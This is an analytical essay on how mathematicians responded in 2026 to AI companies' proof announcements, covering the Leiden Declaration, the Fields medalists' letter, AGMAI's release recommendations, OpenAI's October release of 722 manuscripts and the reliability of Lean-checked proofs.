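In 2026 mathematicians published three statements about how AI companies should treat mathematics. The Leiden Declaration, published in June, is mostly advice to mathematicians. In September, days after the dispute over Navier–Stokes, 25 Fields Medal winners protested the companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. AGMAI followed on September 29 with instructions that a company could carry out.

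### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and historians, met at Leiden University to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. Jim Portegies convened a working group of 16, which spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people soon signed.

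The working group objects to companies that announce results in press releases or blog posts, often with no research paper. These companies seek publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians have been able to evaluate the work. According to Alper and colleagues, such reports tend to exaggerate what the tool did and play down the human work that made it possible. They also lead people to treat success at one mathematical task as a measure of how well a commercial product reasons in general. Marcus had the same worry.

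The group wants mathematical results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, with press releases only in a supporting role. For results obtained with automated tools, it suggests that publishers might also require a human description of the main arguments, a formal proof where appropriate, or outside review before submission. It holds human authors alone responsible for correctness and citations, and says they should disclose in the paper when they can't trace where an idea came from. This last rule is modest but useful, because specialists will then know to look for missing sources.

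The declaration contains surprisingly few recommendations for companies. Most are for mathematicians, professional societies, funders and governments. The part on commercial AI recommends that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and that participants be free to speak openly about company policy. Read literally, these recommendations might not cover a proof that a company produced without academic partners.

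Alper and colleagues admit that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. Mathematicians can only apply pressure indirectly. A mathematician can avoid a company's tools, a journal can require authors to disclose which tools they used, and a funder can turn down a partnership. Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the working group, told Gizmodo (*A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*) that disclosing tool use might be the easiest recommendation to implement. Authors and journals can adopt it without a company's consent. But a company that publishes on its own website instead of submitting to a journal can ignore the whole declaration with little consequence.

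### The Fields medalists' declaration

On September 11, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It came out of a week of discussions. Tao (2026), who posted it on his blog, regretted that the medalists had no time to consult other mathematicians as the Leiden group had done, but said the situation was too urgent to wait. Nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by September 22.

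The medalists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem usually stays open because existing ideas aren't enough to solve it, so a solution has been a reliable sign of a new idea. Other mathematicians then explain and simplify the argument in talks and papers until a student can learn it from a textbook. An AI system can solve the problem without anyone having understood the idea behind the solution. The medalists warn that companies mass-producing such answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They are also concerned about students, because advisers often choose problems for what a student will learn by working on them.

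The medalists also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. The sphere-packing proof is a good example of the citation problem. They say that the companies, among others, must address these issues urgently, but they don't propose a waiting period or list what a company should publish.

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) accepts that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve, as he did when he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), the differences between neighbors (7, 19, 37, 61), and the differences between those (12, 18, 24), which rise by 6 each time. The attempt helped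 him understand difference sequences much better when he met them again in class.

Gowers's main disagreement is about what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Gowers puts himself among those who don't treat understanding as the main priority, and he didn't want to tell them that their temperament was "wrong". He also worried that the community might become bitterly divided. He disclosed that he has contacts at OpenAI, early access to some of its models and free use of its Pro models, and said the company has never paid him.

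This disagreement affects what a disclosure standard should demand. Someone who cares mainly about whether a statement is true would value a correct proof as soon as it comes out, while most of the medalists think it has only a small part of its value until people understand it.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that the medalists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and they accepted the classification of finite simple groups although no individual could fully absorb the thousands of pages of its argument. They also routinely use theorems they haven't digested. On this view,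 building on a machine-written proof that a program has verified extends an existing practice. Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once required great ingenuity but can now be done with a GPS receiver.

Nguyen works for a company that competes to solve these problems, so he has an interest in the outcome, though his argument doesn't depend on that. He is right that mathematicians borrow results they don't understand. In the past they could usually ask someone who did, but there may be nobody who understands a new AI proof. Lean can replace that expert in guaranteeing that the result is true, but it doesn't show which parts of the argument might work elsewhere. Nguyen also doesn't answer the complaints about rushed announcements and missing credit, which would matter even if he were right about understanding.

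M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticized the medalists on different grounds in *Proofs and Prompts*. He saw no reason to expect a corporation to share mathematicians' goals. He also pointed out that universities have rewarded people for producing papers for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at it. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposed giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that mathematicians have traditionally given for proving an open problem. That would give people a career reason to explain AI proofs, which the medalists want someone to do.

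### How AGMAI came about

OpenAI responded to the medalists by asking several mathematicians to form an external advisory board. The mathematicians declined and set up their own group, AGMAI, Melanie Matchett Wood told The Harvard Crimson in *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," she said. *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on September 21, the same day OpenAI said its model had resolved more than 100 open problems. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the results.

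The nine members are unpaid and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. The Institute for Advanced Study provides technical, legal and communications support. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nobody else takes part in the members' conversations, and that they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public apart from confidentiality requirements. Those requirements are understandable, but they prevent outsiders from seeing everything the group knows when it gives advice.

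Some members had earlier dealings with OpenAI. Gowers and Wood had reviewed its unit distance proof in May, and Gowers also had early access to models. These ties are fairly weak, and Wood had used the May review to criticize OpenAI's citations. The group also included Martin Hairer, who had signed the medalists' declaration, so not every member was sympathetic to the companies.

Hairer says he joined partly because companies had been releasing major results on their own websites with what he calls "abject levels of scholarship", and he didn't think mathematicians could complain if they refused to say how to do better. He also thought it would be hypocritical to sign a declaration calling on companies to act and then turn down the first chance to talk to them. Refusing, in his view, would also have let OpenAI present mathematicians as out-of-touch Luddites. He concedes that the nine members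 aren't a representative sample of mathematicians, that companies can ignore them, and that OpenAI will try to use whatever they say for publicity.

Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, doubted that advising companies was useful. He wrote that they could easily have hired mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards. Buzzi has a point, since OpenAI already employed mathematicians when it released the sphere-packing proof. But advice from a company's own staff usually stays private. AGMAI publishes its recommendations, so anyone can compare them with what a company then does.

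The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) raised a more serious problem after the October release. OpenAI had said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on AGMAI's advice. AHM accused the company of claiming legitimacy from the group while ignoring AGMAI's central premise, that companies shouldn't test advanced problems on internal models. Hairer had predicted roughly this use of the group's name. AGMAI could reduce the risk by publishing its own assessment of each release, so readers wouldn't have to rely on the company's account of the advice it followed.

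### What 600 replies can show

AGMAI launched with a feedback form on its website and received more than 600 replies before publishing its recommendations eight days later. It says a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them.

That is weaker support than it may sound, because a plurality can be less than half. The respondents chose to reply and had about a week to hear about the form, perhaps from Tao's blog, where AGMAI had announced it. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond. Mathematicians who opposed any contact with OpenAI may have replied in large numbers or boycotted the form, so it is hard to guess which way the replies lean. The survey also asked about one situation, OpenAI's announcement of many results without details, while the recommendations apply to every AI company.

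AGMAI promised not to publish replies without the writer's approval. It could still have published the questions with a count of the answers, which would have let readers judge how divided the respondents were. The replies are better treated as a source of ideas and objections than as a vote, so the recommendations have to be judged by the reasons given for them.

### Two routes for a proof

AGMAI first divides proofs by whether a person understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, the field's usual customs for preprints, journals and talks apply. The unit distance proof came close to meeting this condition in May because it had nine outside reviewers.

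The other route is for proofs that the people who prompted the AI don't understand. Nobody can then answer a colleague's question about why a step works, or notice that an idea resembles one in an older paper. AGMAI therefore asks the company for much more documentation, and for money to help others understand the proof.

This division leaves a gap, because the requests for prompts, costs and failed attempts apply only to the second route. A company could have one employee study a proof until they understood it, publish the proof as an ordinary preprint, and say little about how its model found it. That would be acceptable for the theorem but not for any claim about the model. The Leiden group's proposal that every paper include a section on tools and computing resources would fill part of the gap.

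### What the company should publish

AGMAI proposes that the company do the tedious work before release instead of leaving it to mathematicians afterward. The company should search the literature for ideas related to those in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the same ideas independently. This rule is meant to prevent failures like the one in the sphere-packing proof. It also avoids the argument about whether an omission was plagiarism, because the company must cite the papers either way.

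A model should then rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AI-written proofs can be wordy and full of invented terms, or too compressed for an expert to follow, as one reviewer found with OpenAI's chapter on Ehrhart's conjecture. AGMAI accepts that current models may not match a good human author, but says companies should still do the best they can.

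The finished papers should go to a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. Each paper needs a permanent, citable identifier, and the repository should record every later change. A company that hosts its own papers can replace a file and leave readers unsure what the original said, as Sakana did with its announcement and OpenAI may have done with the sphere-packing manuscript. AGMAI would also like readers to be able to comment on the papers, so that objections appear next to the proof.

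For every result, the company should publish a process record with the model's name, the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and at least a summary of the chain of thought (the text a model writes while working toward an answer). AGMAI strongly encourages companies to add the model's first drafts. Readers can't tell from a polished proof alone how much people helped or whether a hint in the prompt gave away the key idea.

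In a priority dispute like the one over Navier–Stokes, the prompts would be most useful if they were dated, but AGMAI doesn't explicitly request dates. A summary of the chain of thought is also limited, because the company decides what goes into it.

AGMAI also calls for proofs to be formalized "as far as possible". The company should supply a challenge file containing only the formal statement, for use with a program called comparator, which checks that the Lean proof establishes that statement and not an easier one. A person checking that the formal statement matches the original mathematical claim can then concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses instead of the whole Lean file. Alper and colleagues consider this translation between human and computer-encoded mathematics the hard part of trusting a formal proof.

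Formalization is the only item that AGMAI expressly allows a company to postpone. If it would cause unacceptable delay, the company can release the proof and state clearly what Lean has checked so far, including which accepted results the formal version assumes.

Finally, the company should explain how it came to use AI on each problem. In the Navier–Stokes case, the company would have had to report at the start that a rumor about other people's progress had helped prompt the attempt. When a company releases many results together, it should also report how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve, so that it can't advertise only its successes.

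The phrase "of comparable difficulty" is a loophole. Suppose a model tries 1,000 open problems and solves 100. The company might decide that 700 of the failures were harder than the solved problems, and report 100 successes out of 300. It might even believe this, since a problem will look harder after the model fails to solve it. A full list of the problems attempted would be more reliable, and the company could write it before starting.

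### Who pays for understanding

After release, AGMAI expects companies to help pay for the work of understanding their proofs. Alonso's Spanish summary, *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026), gives grants and conferences as examples. The amount should depend on how important and complex the results are. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money, without input from the companies or AGMAI.

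The rule is meant to stop companies from passing the cost of understanding their proofs on to mathematicians. For a few hundred dollars, a model can produce a proof that takes specialists months to understand, and the company gets the publicity while universities pay the specialists. Using outside institutions should also prevent a company from rewarding friendly mathematicians or withholding money from critics.

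Grants for studying AI proofs wouldn't give mathematicians full control of their own agenda, though. AGMAI wants human understanding to develop in a way that is "organic and community led", but these grants would draw people toward whatever problems the models happened to solve. Scientific American describes a related concern behind the Leiden Declaration, that companies may pick questions that show off their models but matter little to mathematics. Research grants that aren't tied to particular proofs would reduce this influence.

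### Stop testing, but release quickly

Before any of these steps, AGMAI asks companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" that other researchers can't use. It says it doesn't endorse the practice and offers its advice only because companies are doing it anyway. The document's first principle is that companies should release significant results "as soon as possible".

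The two positions are consistent, because one is about whether a company should produce such results privately and the other is about what it owes people once it has them. Both address the unfairness of people outside a company spending years on a problem that the company knows is solved.

AGMAI objects to private models and isn't asking mathematicians or companies to give up AI. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the recommendations on Mastodon, took them to mean that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models. A student could then try the same model as the company on a thesis problem, and the company would have less of a head start. But a company may have safety reasons for keeping a model internal. In that case, AGMAI is asking it to leave open problems alone until it can release the model, which might delay a useful theorem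 by months or longer. Someone with Nguyen's views would consider that delay a real loss.

Incentives make the positions harder to reconcile. Fast publication gives a company the attention that makes private testing worthwhile, and following expert advice makes the release look respectable. AGMAI's other recommendations weaken this incentive, since a company that credits earlier work, reports its failures, avoids marketing and pays for human study benefits less from each proof. The recommendations are therefore coherent if a company adopts all of them, but adopting only the request for speed encourages it to do what AGMAI opposes.

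Documenting a result also delays its release. AGMAI proposes that models do the citation search and rewriting, that formalization follow later if necessary, and that human understanding wait until after release. That order is sensible, because a late Lean file does less damage than a missing citation. But AGMAI sets no deadline beyond "as soon as possible", so a company can always say that it is still improving the papers, and critics have little basis for calling it late.

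OpenAI had ruled out advice on the first question. *OpenAI Creates an Advisory Group on Mathematics* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the company's announcement that the group would not be responsible for advising it on how to pace its internal progress. AGMAI still opened its recommendations by asking companies to stop, which is good evidence of its independence, though it has no power to compel them.

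Mathematicians disagree about what to do next. AHM wants them to stop working with OpenAI, which would deprive the company of people to check, explain and praise its proofs. A boycott would have to be wide to work, because OpenAI needed only nine outside mathematicians for its announcement in May. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met and took nearly the opposite view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with companies, guided by mathematicians, and changes to what universities reward when they hire. Universities can change their hiring without any company's agreement, and doing so would answer Doğan's complaint that the profession has long rewarded output.

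## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026

On October 6, a week after AGMAI published its recommendations, OpenAI released the results that AGMAI had been advising it about. In September the company had mentioned more than 100 solved problems. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, all from the internal model that had found the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI warned that some manuscripts might contain errors, and it withdrew three the next day.

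### What OpenAI posted

OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and track changes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company's rules are to fix problems quickly and keep every earlier version public, and that each paper has a citation block so others can cite it.

The results come from most areas of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. According to the title of one paper, on a problem related to the unit distance problem, five colors aren't enough to color the plane so that points an inch apart always have different colors. The guide quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

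*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) begins with a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line, at 1/2. Before this proof, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. The new proof excludes them from a quarter of it, where the real part is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari called this "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis.

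OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, and that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Navier–Stokes proof had taken thousands of agents. The two results that didn't follow the usual procedure were the zeta proof, whose write-up a person edited for readability, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. Leech and colleagues suspect that the zeta proof took far more than three hours of computing, which would make the average a poor guide to how much computing the most impressive results needed.

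### How often the model succeeded

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one problem, the success rate is about 9.3%.

The 9.3% figure is generous because it includes problems that OpenAI doesn't claim to have fully solved. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions in special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions lowers the rate to 5.9%. However, 9.3% may be slightly too low in that some groups settle more than one conjecture.

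Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier announcement had put the rate at 45%. At that rate, 4,000 problems would have yielded 1,800 solutions. Both the earlier and later figures may still be accurate. If the "more than 100" solved problems OpenAI reported in September were 45% of a first set, that set contained somewhat more than 220 problems. OpenAI may have chosen them because they looked promising, and a model that does well on a short, well-chosen list can do much worse on a long one. But this is a guess about how OpenAI chose the problems, and a company that advertises a success rate should say which problems the rate covers.

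Mathematicians can use the 372 results regardless of the success rate. The rate matters more to people who want to know what the model can do, and it changes the estimate of how much computing each success took. The model made nearly 11 attempts for each success. If failed attempts used about as much computing as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking instead of three. OpenAI's total number of attempts makes this estimate possible. In August, Noam Brown had said only that the company had tried other major problems without success.

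### Which results a computer has checked

Reports agree that Lean had checked 42% of the release, a figure that refers to manuscripts rather than problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, reports that OpenAI had formalized 300 "top-line results" out of 719 manuscripts, or 41.7%. The total is 719 because three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn. Leech and colleagues give the 42% figure straight after discussing the 372 problems, so it could be misread as about 156 problems.

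The share of groups will differ because groups vary in size and can contain both checked and unchecked papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* puts a "Lean" badge on any group that has a formalization in the repository, so readers still have to find out which of the group's papers the badge covers. "Top-line" also suggests that OpenAI formalized a paper's main theorem but perhaps not all of the rest.

On October 10 Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of the formalized results match the theorems they are meant to express. How much this matters depends on the theorem. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics for Lean. That leaves little room for a mistake or a trick, and an outsider has already repeated the check. A theorem about newer or more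 obscure objects may need pages of new definitions, any of which could be subtly wrong.

Some unchecked papers also depend on one another. One 62-page manuscript argues that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. A correct proof would settle a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, so a specialist who finds no error in the 62 pages has checked only part of the argument. No one had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote.

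### Three withdrawals and about fourteen repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, according to its public revision log, which Retraction Watch cites in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong plus or minus sign in one manuscript invalidated its argument, and two other papers had used the same construction. By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, according to Leech and colleagues, who consider that normal for research at this level.

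Within four days, readers had found errors that led to the withdrawal of 3 of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%. Counting repaired manuscripts as well brings the figure to 2.4%. Most of the manuscripts had probably not had a careful reader by then, so neither figure can be treated as an error rate. The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake, which makes them closer to one error than to three, and a repair can be anything from fixing a misprint to filling a gap in the proof.

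The denominator is also wrong, because most of the risk is in the 419 manuscripts that weren't checked in Lean. A Lean-checked theorem can fail only if its formal statement is wrong or, very improbably, if Lean itself is. Readers also don't choose papers at random. They probably started with the famous problems, where OpenAI may have been more careful than usual.

Checking a random sample would give an estimate of how many of the unformalized manuscripts have serious errors. Suppose specialists picked 60 of them at random, checked each one completely and found no serious errors. If 5% of all the unformalized manuscripts were seriously wrong, the chance of this result would be less than 1 in 20 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so the true rate would very likely be below 5%. Such a check would give mathematicians much better evidence about whether to rely on the rest than a running count of withdrawals does,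 and OpenAI could have commissioned one before October 6.

### The release compared with AGMAI's recommendations

The table compares what AGMAI had asked for with what OpenAI had done by about October 10.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that others can't use | Tried about 4,000 problems on an unreleased model and said it would continue such tests | Not met |
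| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published manuscripts 15 days after announcing that it had results | Met |
| Find and cite the sources of ideas, and write conventional papers | Posted the results as papers, and promised better citations and exposition in future releases | Partly met |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives | Not met |
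| Give each paper a permanent identifier and record every change | Kept earlier versions and a revision log, and gave each paper a citation block | Partly met |
| Publish the prompts, time, cost and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing cost for the rest | Partly met |
| Formalize as far as possible, and state what remains | Formalized 300 top-line results, warned about the others and promised more | Partly met |
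| Report how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones it failed to solve | Reported a total of about 4,000 attempted | Partly met |
| Pay for human understanding, with independent nonprofits choosing what to fund | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs, with details to follow | Partly met |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. AGMAI allows formalization to follow later, so the 42% understates how close OpenAI comes to meeting that request. The citation row relies largely on OpenAI's promise to improve its citations, which is an admission that they need improving.

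OpenAI openly disagreed with its advisers on the first row. It wrote that it had to keep testing its unreleased models on mathematics and other sciences because it wanted to give scientists access to the model. A company does need to test a model before letting people use it, but it can do so on solved problems, or on open problems chosen with the people working on them. Trying 4,000 open problems and publishing hundreds of answers goes well beyond a safety check. Constantin quotes AGMAI's warning that private models could create a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", and the October release fits that description fairly well.

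The missing prompts are the hardest omission to excuse. Formalizing a proof or tracing its ideas through the literature can delay a release, but publishing prompts takes little time. If nearly every paper came from a single prompt, OpenAI already had the prompts, and they would probably fit in one file. Readers could then have checked them for hints. OpenAI may regard its prompts as a trade secret, or they may be so repetitive that it thought ten were enough, though it could have said so in a sentence.

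Leech and colleagues also object to calling the ten published summaries "reasoning traces", because they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts and not the reasoning itself. "Three hours of ChatGPT Pro" is an awkward unit, which they could convert only to a range of 1 million to 20 million tokens, or roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI presumably knows the exact number of tokens.

OpenAI's control of the repository has done less damage so far. GitHub's history makes changes visible, anyone can keep a copy, and OpenAI publicly recorded its withdrawals within a day. That is a better record than Sakana left. But OpenAI still decides what counts as an error, when to withdraw a paper and whether a critic's objection appears next to it.

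Alternatives were at an early stage. Two weeks before the release, *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposed a public site where mathematicians could examine, correct, attribute and eventually validate AI-generated results. Trombetti, a professor in Naples, had been developing it for about a month with a few friends and colleagues. Such a new site might well have struggled with 722 manuscripts at once, but OpenAI could have posted the ten documented results there as a trial. Harvard CMSA reports that the mathematicians who met at Harvard later in October also recommended that the community build connected, curated repositories.

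### What quick publication achieved

The main argument for releasing the manuscripts is that people shouldn't spend years on problems that a company has already solved. This argument is strong, and it was especially strong in September, when OpenAI hadn't yet named the problems it had solved and anyone working on a well-known open problem had reason to wonder whether it was one of them. The release ended that uncertainty after 15 days.

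But a list of the solved problems would have ended the wasted effort on the first day. A doctoral student deciding whether to carry on needs to know that a solution exists and whether the conjecture turned out true or false. The full proof can come a little later. Preventing wasted effort is therefore a reason to name the problems at once, but a weaker reason to post hundreds of unchecked proofs on the same day.

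The second benefit is faster correction, and the sign error seems to be an example. Readers of a proof have everything they need to find a mistake, whereas OPERA's readers couldn't inspect the faulty cable. But another week of checking before publication might have caught an error that came to light within a day. It would help to know whether an outside reader, an OpenAI employee or another AI system found it.

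Other mathematicians have also begun to build on the results. Leech and colleagues link to a follow-up paper on the zeta proof that appeared within days, and they say four other papers in OpenAI's release cite that proof. The follow-up paper is better evidence because it shows someone outside OpenAI using the result. It is only one example, but it would be unreasonable to expect many after four days. The zeta proof had also been completely checked in Lean, so readers could build on it with little risk. Anyone who wants to use an unformalized result has to check it first or accept that their own theorem may fail if the result is wrong.

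### Who pays for checking

More than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions, using words such as "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented". According to the report's headline, the field would need years to make sense of the release. Signal Desk adds that the burden of checking is "landing on everyone else".

If one specialist needed a week to review each manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take one person about 15 years, working 48 weeks a year. A hundred specialists could finish in a little over seven weeks if they had no other work and each manuscript went to the right specialist.

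Lean reduces the total checking time. If confirming a formal statement takes a day instead of a week, the 300 formalized results would take 60 weeks and the other 419 manuscripts would take 419, or about ten years altogether instead of 15. The one-week assumption is crude. Some papers will take an afternoon, but most people would need much longer than a week to follow the 199 pages on the zeta function. Only 78 of the 372 main results are counterexamples, which are sometimes quicker to verify because a reader may be able to test the example directly.

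Volunteers probably won't cover the whole release. The audit of OpenAI's ten August results gathered only 18 reports, and the same coverage for 372 groups would take about 670.

OpenAI could easily afford to pay for the checking. If each manuscript took a specialist one week, at $3,000 a week (another illustrative figure), checking all 722 would cost about $2.2 million, in the same range as what its executives said the company spent on Navier–Stokes. Finding enough qualified people would be harder, because for some of these problems only a handful of mathematicians may be able to check a proof in a week, and they have students to supervise and papers of their own to write. Payment would compensate them for the interruption but wouldn't increase the number of people able to do the work.

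The burden of checking the proofs falls mostly on mathematicians who were already working on the problems, and they had no say in it. A mathematician who has spent three years on one of the 372 problems can't publish on it without reading OpenAI's proof, which may be unformalized, badly explained and dependent on two others. Nobody has to check the minor results that no one was working on. Those manuscripts can sit on GitHub until someone needs them, like ordinary preprints, many of which get few readers.

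OpenAI's promise of workshops and conferences only partly addresses this. The money is meant for understanding "major results produced by AI", so it will probably go to work on the zeta function rather than to the 300th manuscript on the list. Workshops also come after someone has done the first careful reading. If independent nonprofits distribute the money, as AGMAI advises, they could also pay for those first readings and for the random sample of 60 papers, which would take one person little more than a year at one week per paper.

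Universities will have to take on some of the extra work in any case. The Harvard summit's participants admit that many of the changes they propose for reviewing and hiring "may temporarily place greater burdens on faculty". They also want formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries of definitions. That would eventually make it quicker to check that a formal statement matches the intended mathematical claim, but it would give experts more work now.

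Quick publication can't do much for researchers whose problems the model has already solved. Once the model has solved a student's thesis problem, the student can no longer solve it first, whether or not OpenAI publishes, and keeping the proof secret would only leave the student to waste more months on it. The harm comes from OpenAI's decision to try 4,000 open problems in private, which is why AGMAI put its objection to that decision first.

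### The call to stop working with OpenAI

AHM issued its statement on October 7, and Terence Tao reposted it as a guest post on his blog the same day. AHM wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It rejected the idea that the release advances mathematics, accused OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

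The charge of total disregard is too strong. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, warned readers about errors, kept a public log and withdrew faulty papers promptly, which is more than many human authors do. AHM's claim that OpenAI ignored its advisers' first request is stronger, and the table supports it.

Whether AHM is right to deny that the release advances mathematics depends on what one thinks mathematics is for. Someone who shares the Fields medalists' view could say that a proof nobody has absorbed is not yet an advance. That view is harder to defend for the zeta result, which other people were using within the week. AHM also begins its statement by mentioning lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of plagiarism and copyright infringement. The lawsuits may affect how much mathematicians trust the company, but not whether the manuscripts are correct.

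A boycott by outside mathematicians wouldn't have stopped this release. OpenAI says a single prompt was enough to produce most of the papers, so outside mathematicians had little to do with producing them. If they stopped checking the results and advising the company, it would lose some credibility, but everyone else would have fewer ways to tell which papers are sound, and researchers working on the affected problems would still have to read them. A mathematician who refuses to advise OpenAI could still publish independent reviews of its manuscripts, which seems compatible with AHM's aims.

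The mathematicians who advised OpenAI were also reserved about the release. AGMAI called it "the beginning, not the completion", and Constantin reported that a mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that OpenAI had properly checked all the results.

### Releasing results in stages

OpenAI could have published the manuscripts in stages. On October 6 it might have posted the Lean-checked papers, with a list of all 372 problems and the model's claimed result for each. The remaining 419 manuscripts could then have followed in batches of about 50 a week, grouped by field, until around the start of December. Specialists would have had time to work through one batch before the next arrived. If a batch contained many errors, OpenAI could have stopped and checked the rest more carefully.

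A two-month delay would have left some people knowing that their problem was solved but unable to see how. It would also have gone against AGMAI's request for release "as soon as possible," and a delay of only two weeks brought most of the benefit of outside review for the unit distance proof. A reasonable compromise would have been to let anyone working on a listed problem ask for its manuscript early. Alternatively, OpenAI could have posted everything at once and marked how thoroughly it had checked each paper and which other papers each one depends on, so that readers knew where to start. This would have avoided any delay and warned readers that the 62-page proof about equations depends on two unconfirmed results.

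Advance notice would help people whose projects are nearly finished. OpenAI in effect gave 15 days' notice in September, but it didn't name the problems, so the notice mostly caused worry. If OpenAI had named them, a mathematician with an almost complete proof could have posted it before seeing OpenAI's, and both could then have received credit for independent work.

Naming a problem also lets rival laboratories know that it can be solved. OpenAI had put thousands of agents to work after only a rumor about Navier–Stokes, and another company could do the same with a list of 372 problems and publish first. OpenAI could protect its priority by posting cryptographic fingerprints of the manuscripts along with the list. An individual mathematician could do this too, but a company's agents might still solve the rest of the problem before the notice period ended. The notice period should therefore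 be short, perhaps two weeks, and companies that receive the notice should agree not to use it to choose problems to work on.

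## Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis: an outside committee and a proof checker

In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, each announced a computer-checked proof about a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI gave its proof, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, to five outside scientists, who withheld it while they examined it. Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis for anyone to download, although nobody, himself included, understood all of it. Even though a program had verified every step of the Yang–Mills proof, the reviewers still had important work to do before its release, mainly because its theorem is much harder to state than the Riemann hypothesis.

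### What Lean checks

Every Lean proof goes through the kernel, a small program that compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The larger programs around the kernel, which help people and AI systems write proofs, may have bugs, but the kernel still checks every step they produce.

The kernel can have bugs too. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, his blog about Lean, the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard mentions one that affected Lean's logic. The usual protection is to run the proof through other kernels, written by other people in other programming languages, because they are unlikely to have the same bug.

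A proof also has to start from assumptions. The documentation of the checking program *SafeVerify* lists Lean's three standard axioms. One lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty, and the other two concern when things count as equal. If an author adds the Riemann hypothesis as a fourth axiom, its "proof" takes one line and the kernel accepts it. Checkers therefore list every axiom a theorem depends on, and people decide which ones to allow.

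### How Lean can prove the wrong thing

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. For example, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another in Lean has to give a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0 instead of −1.

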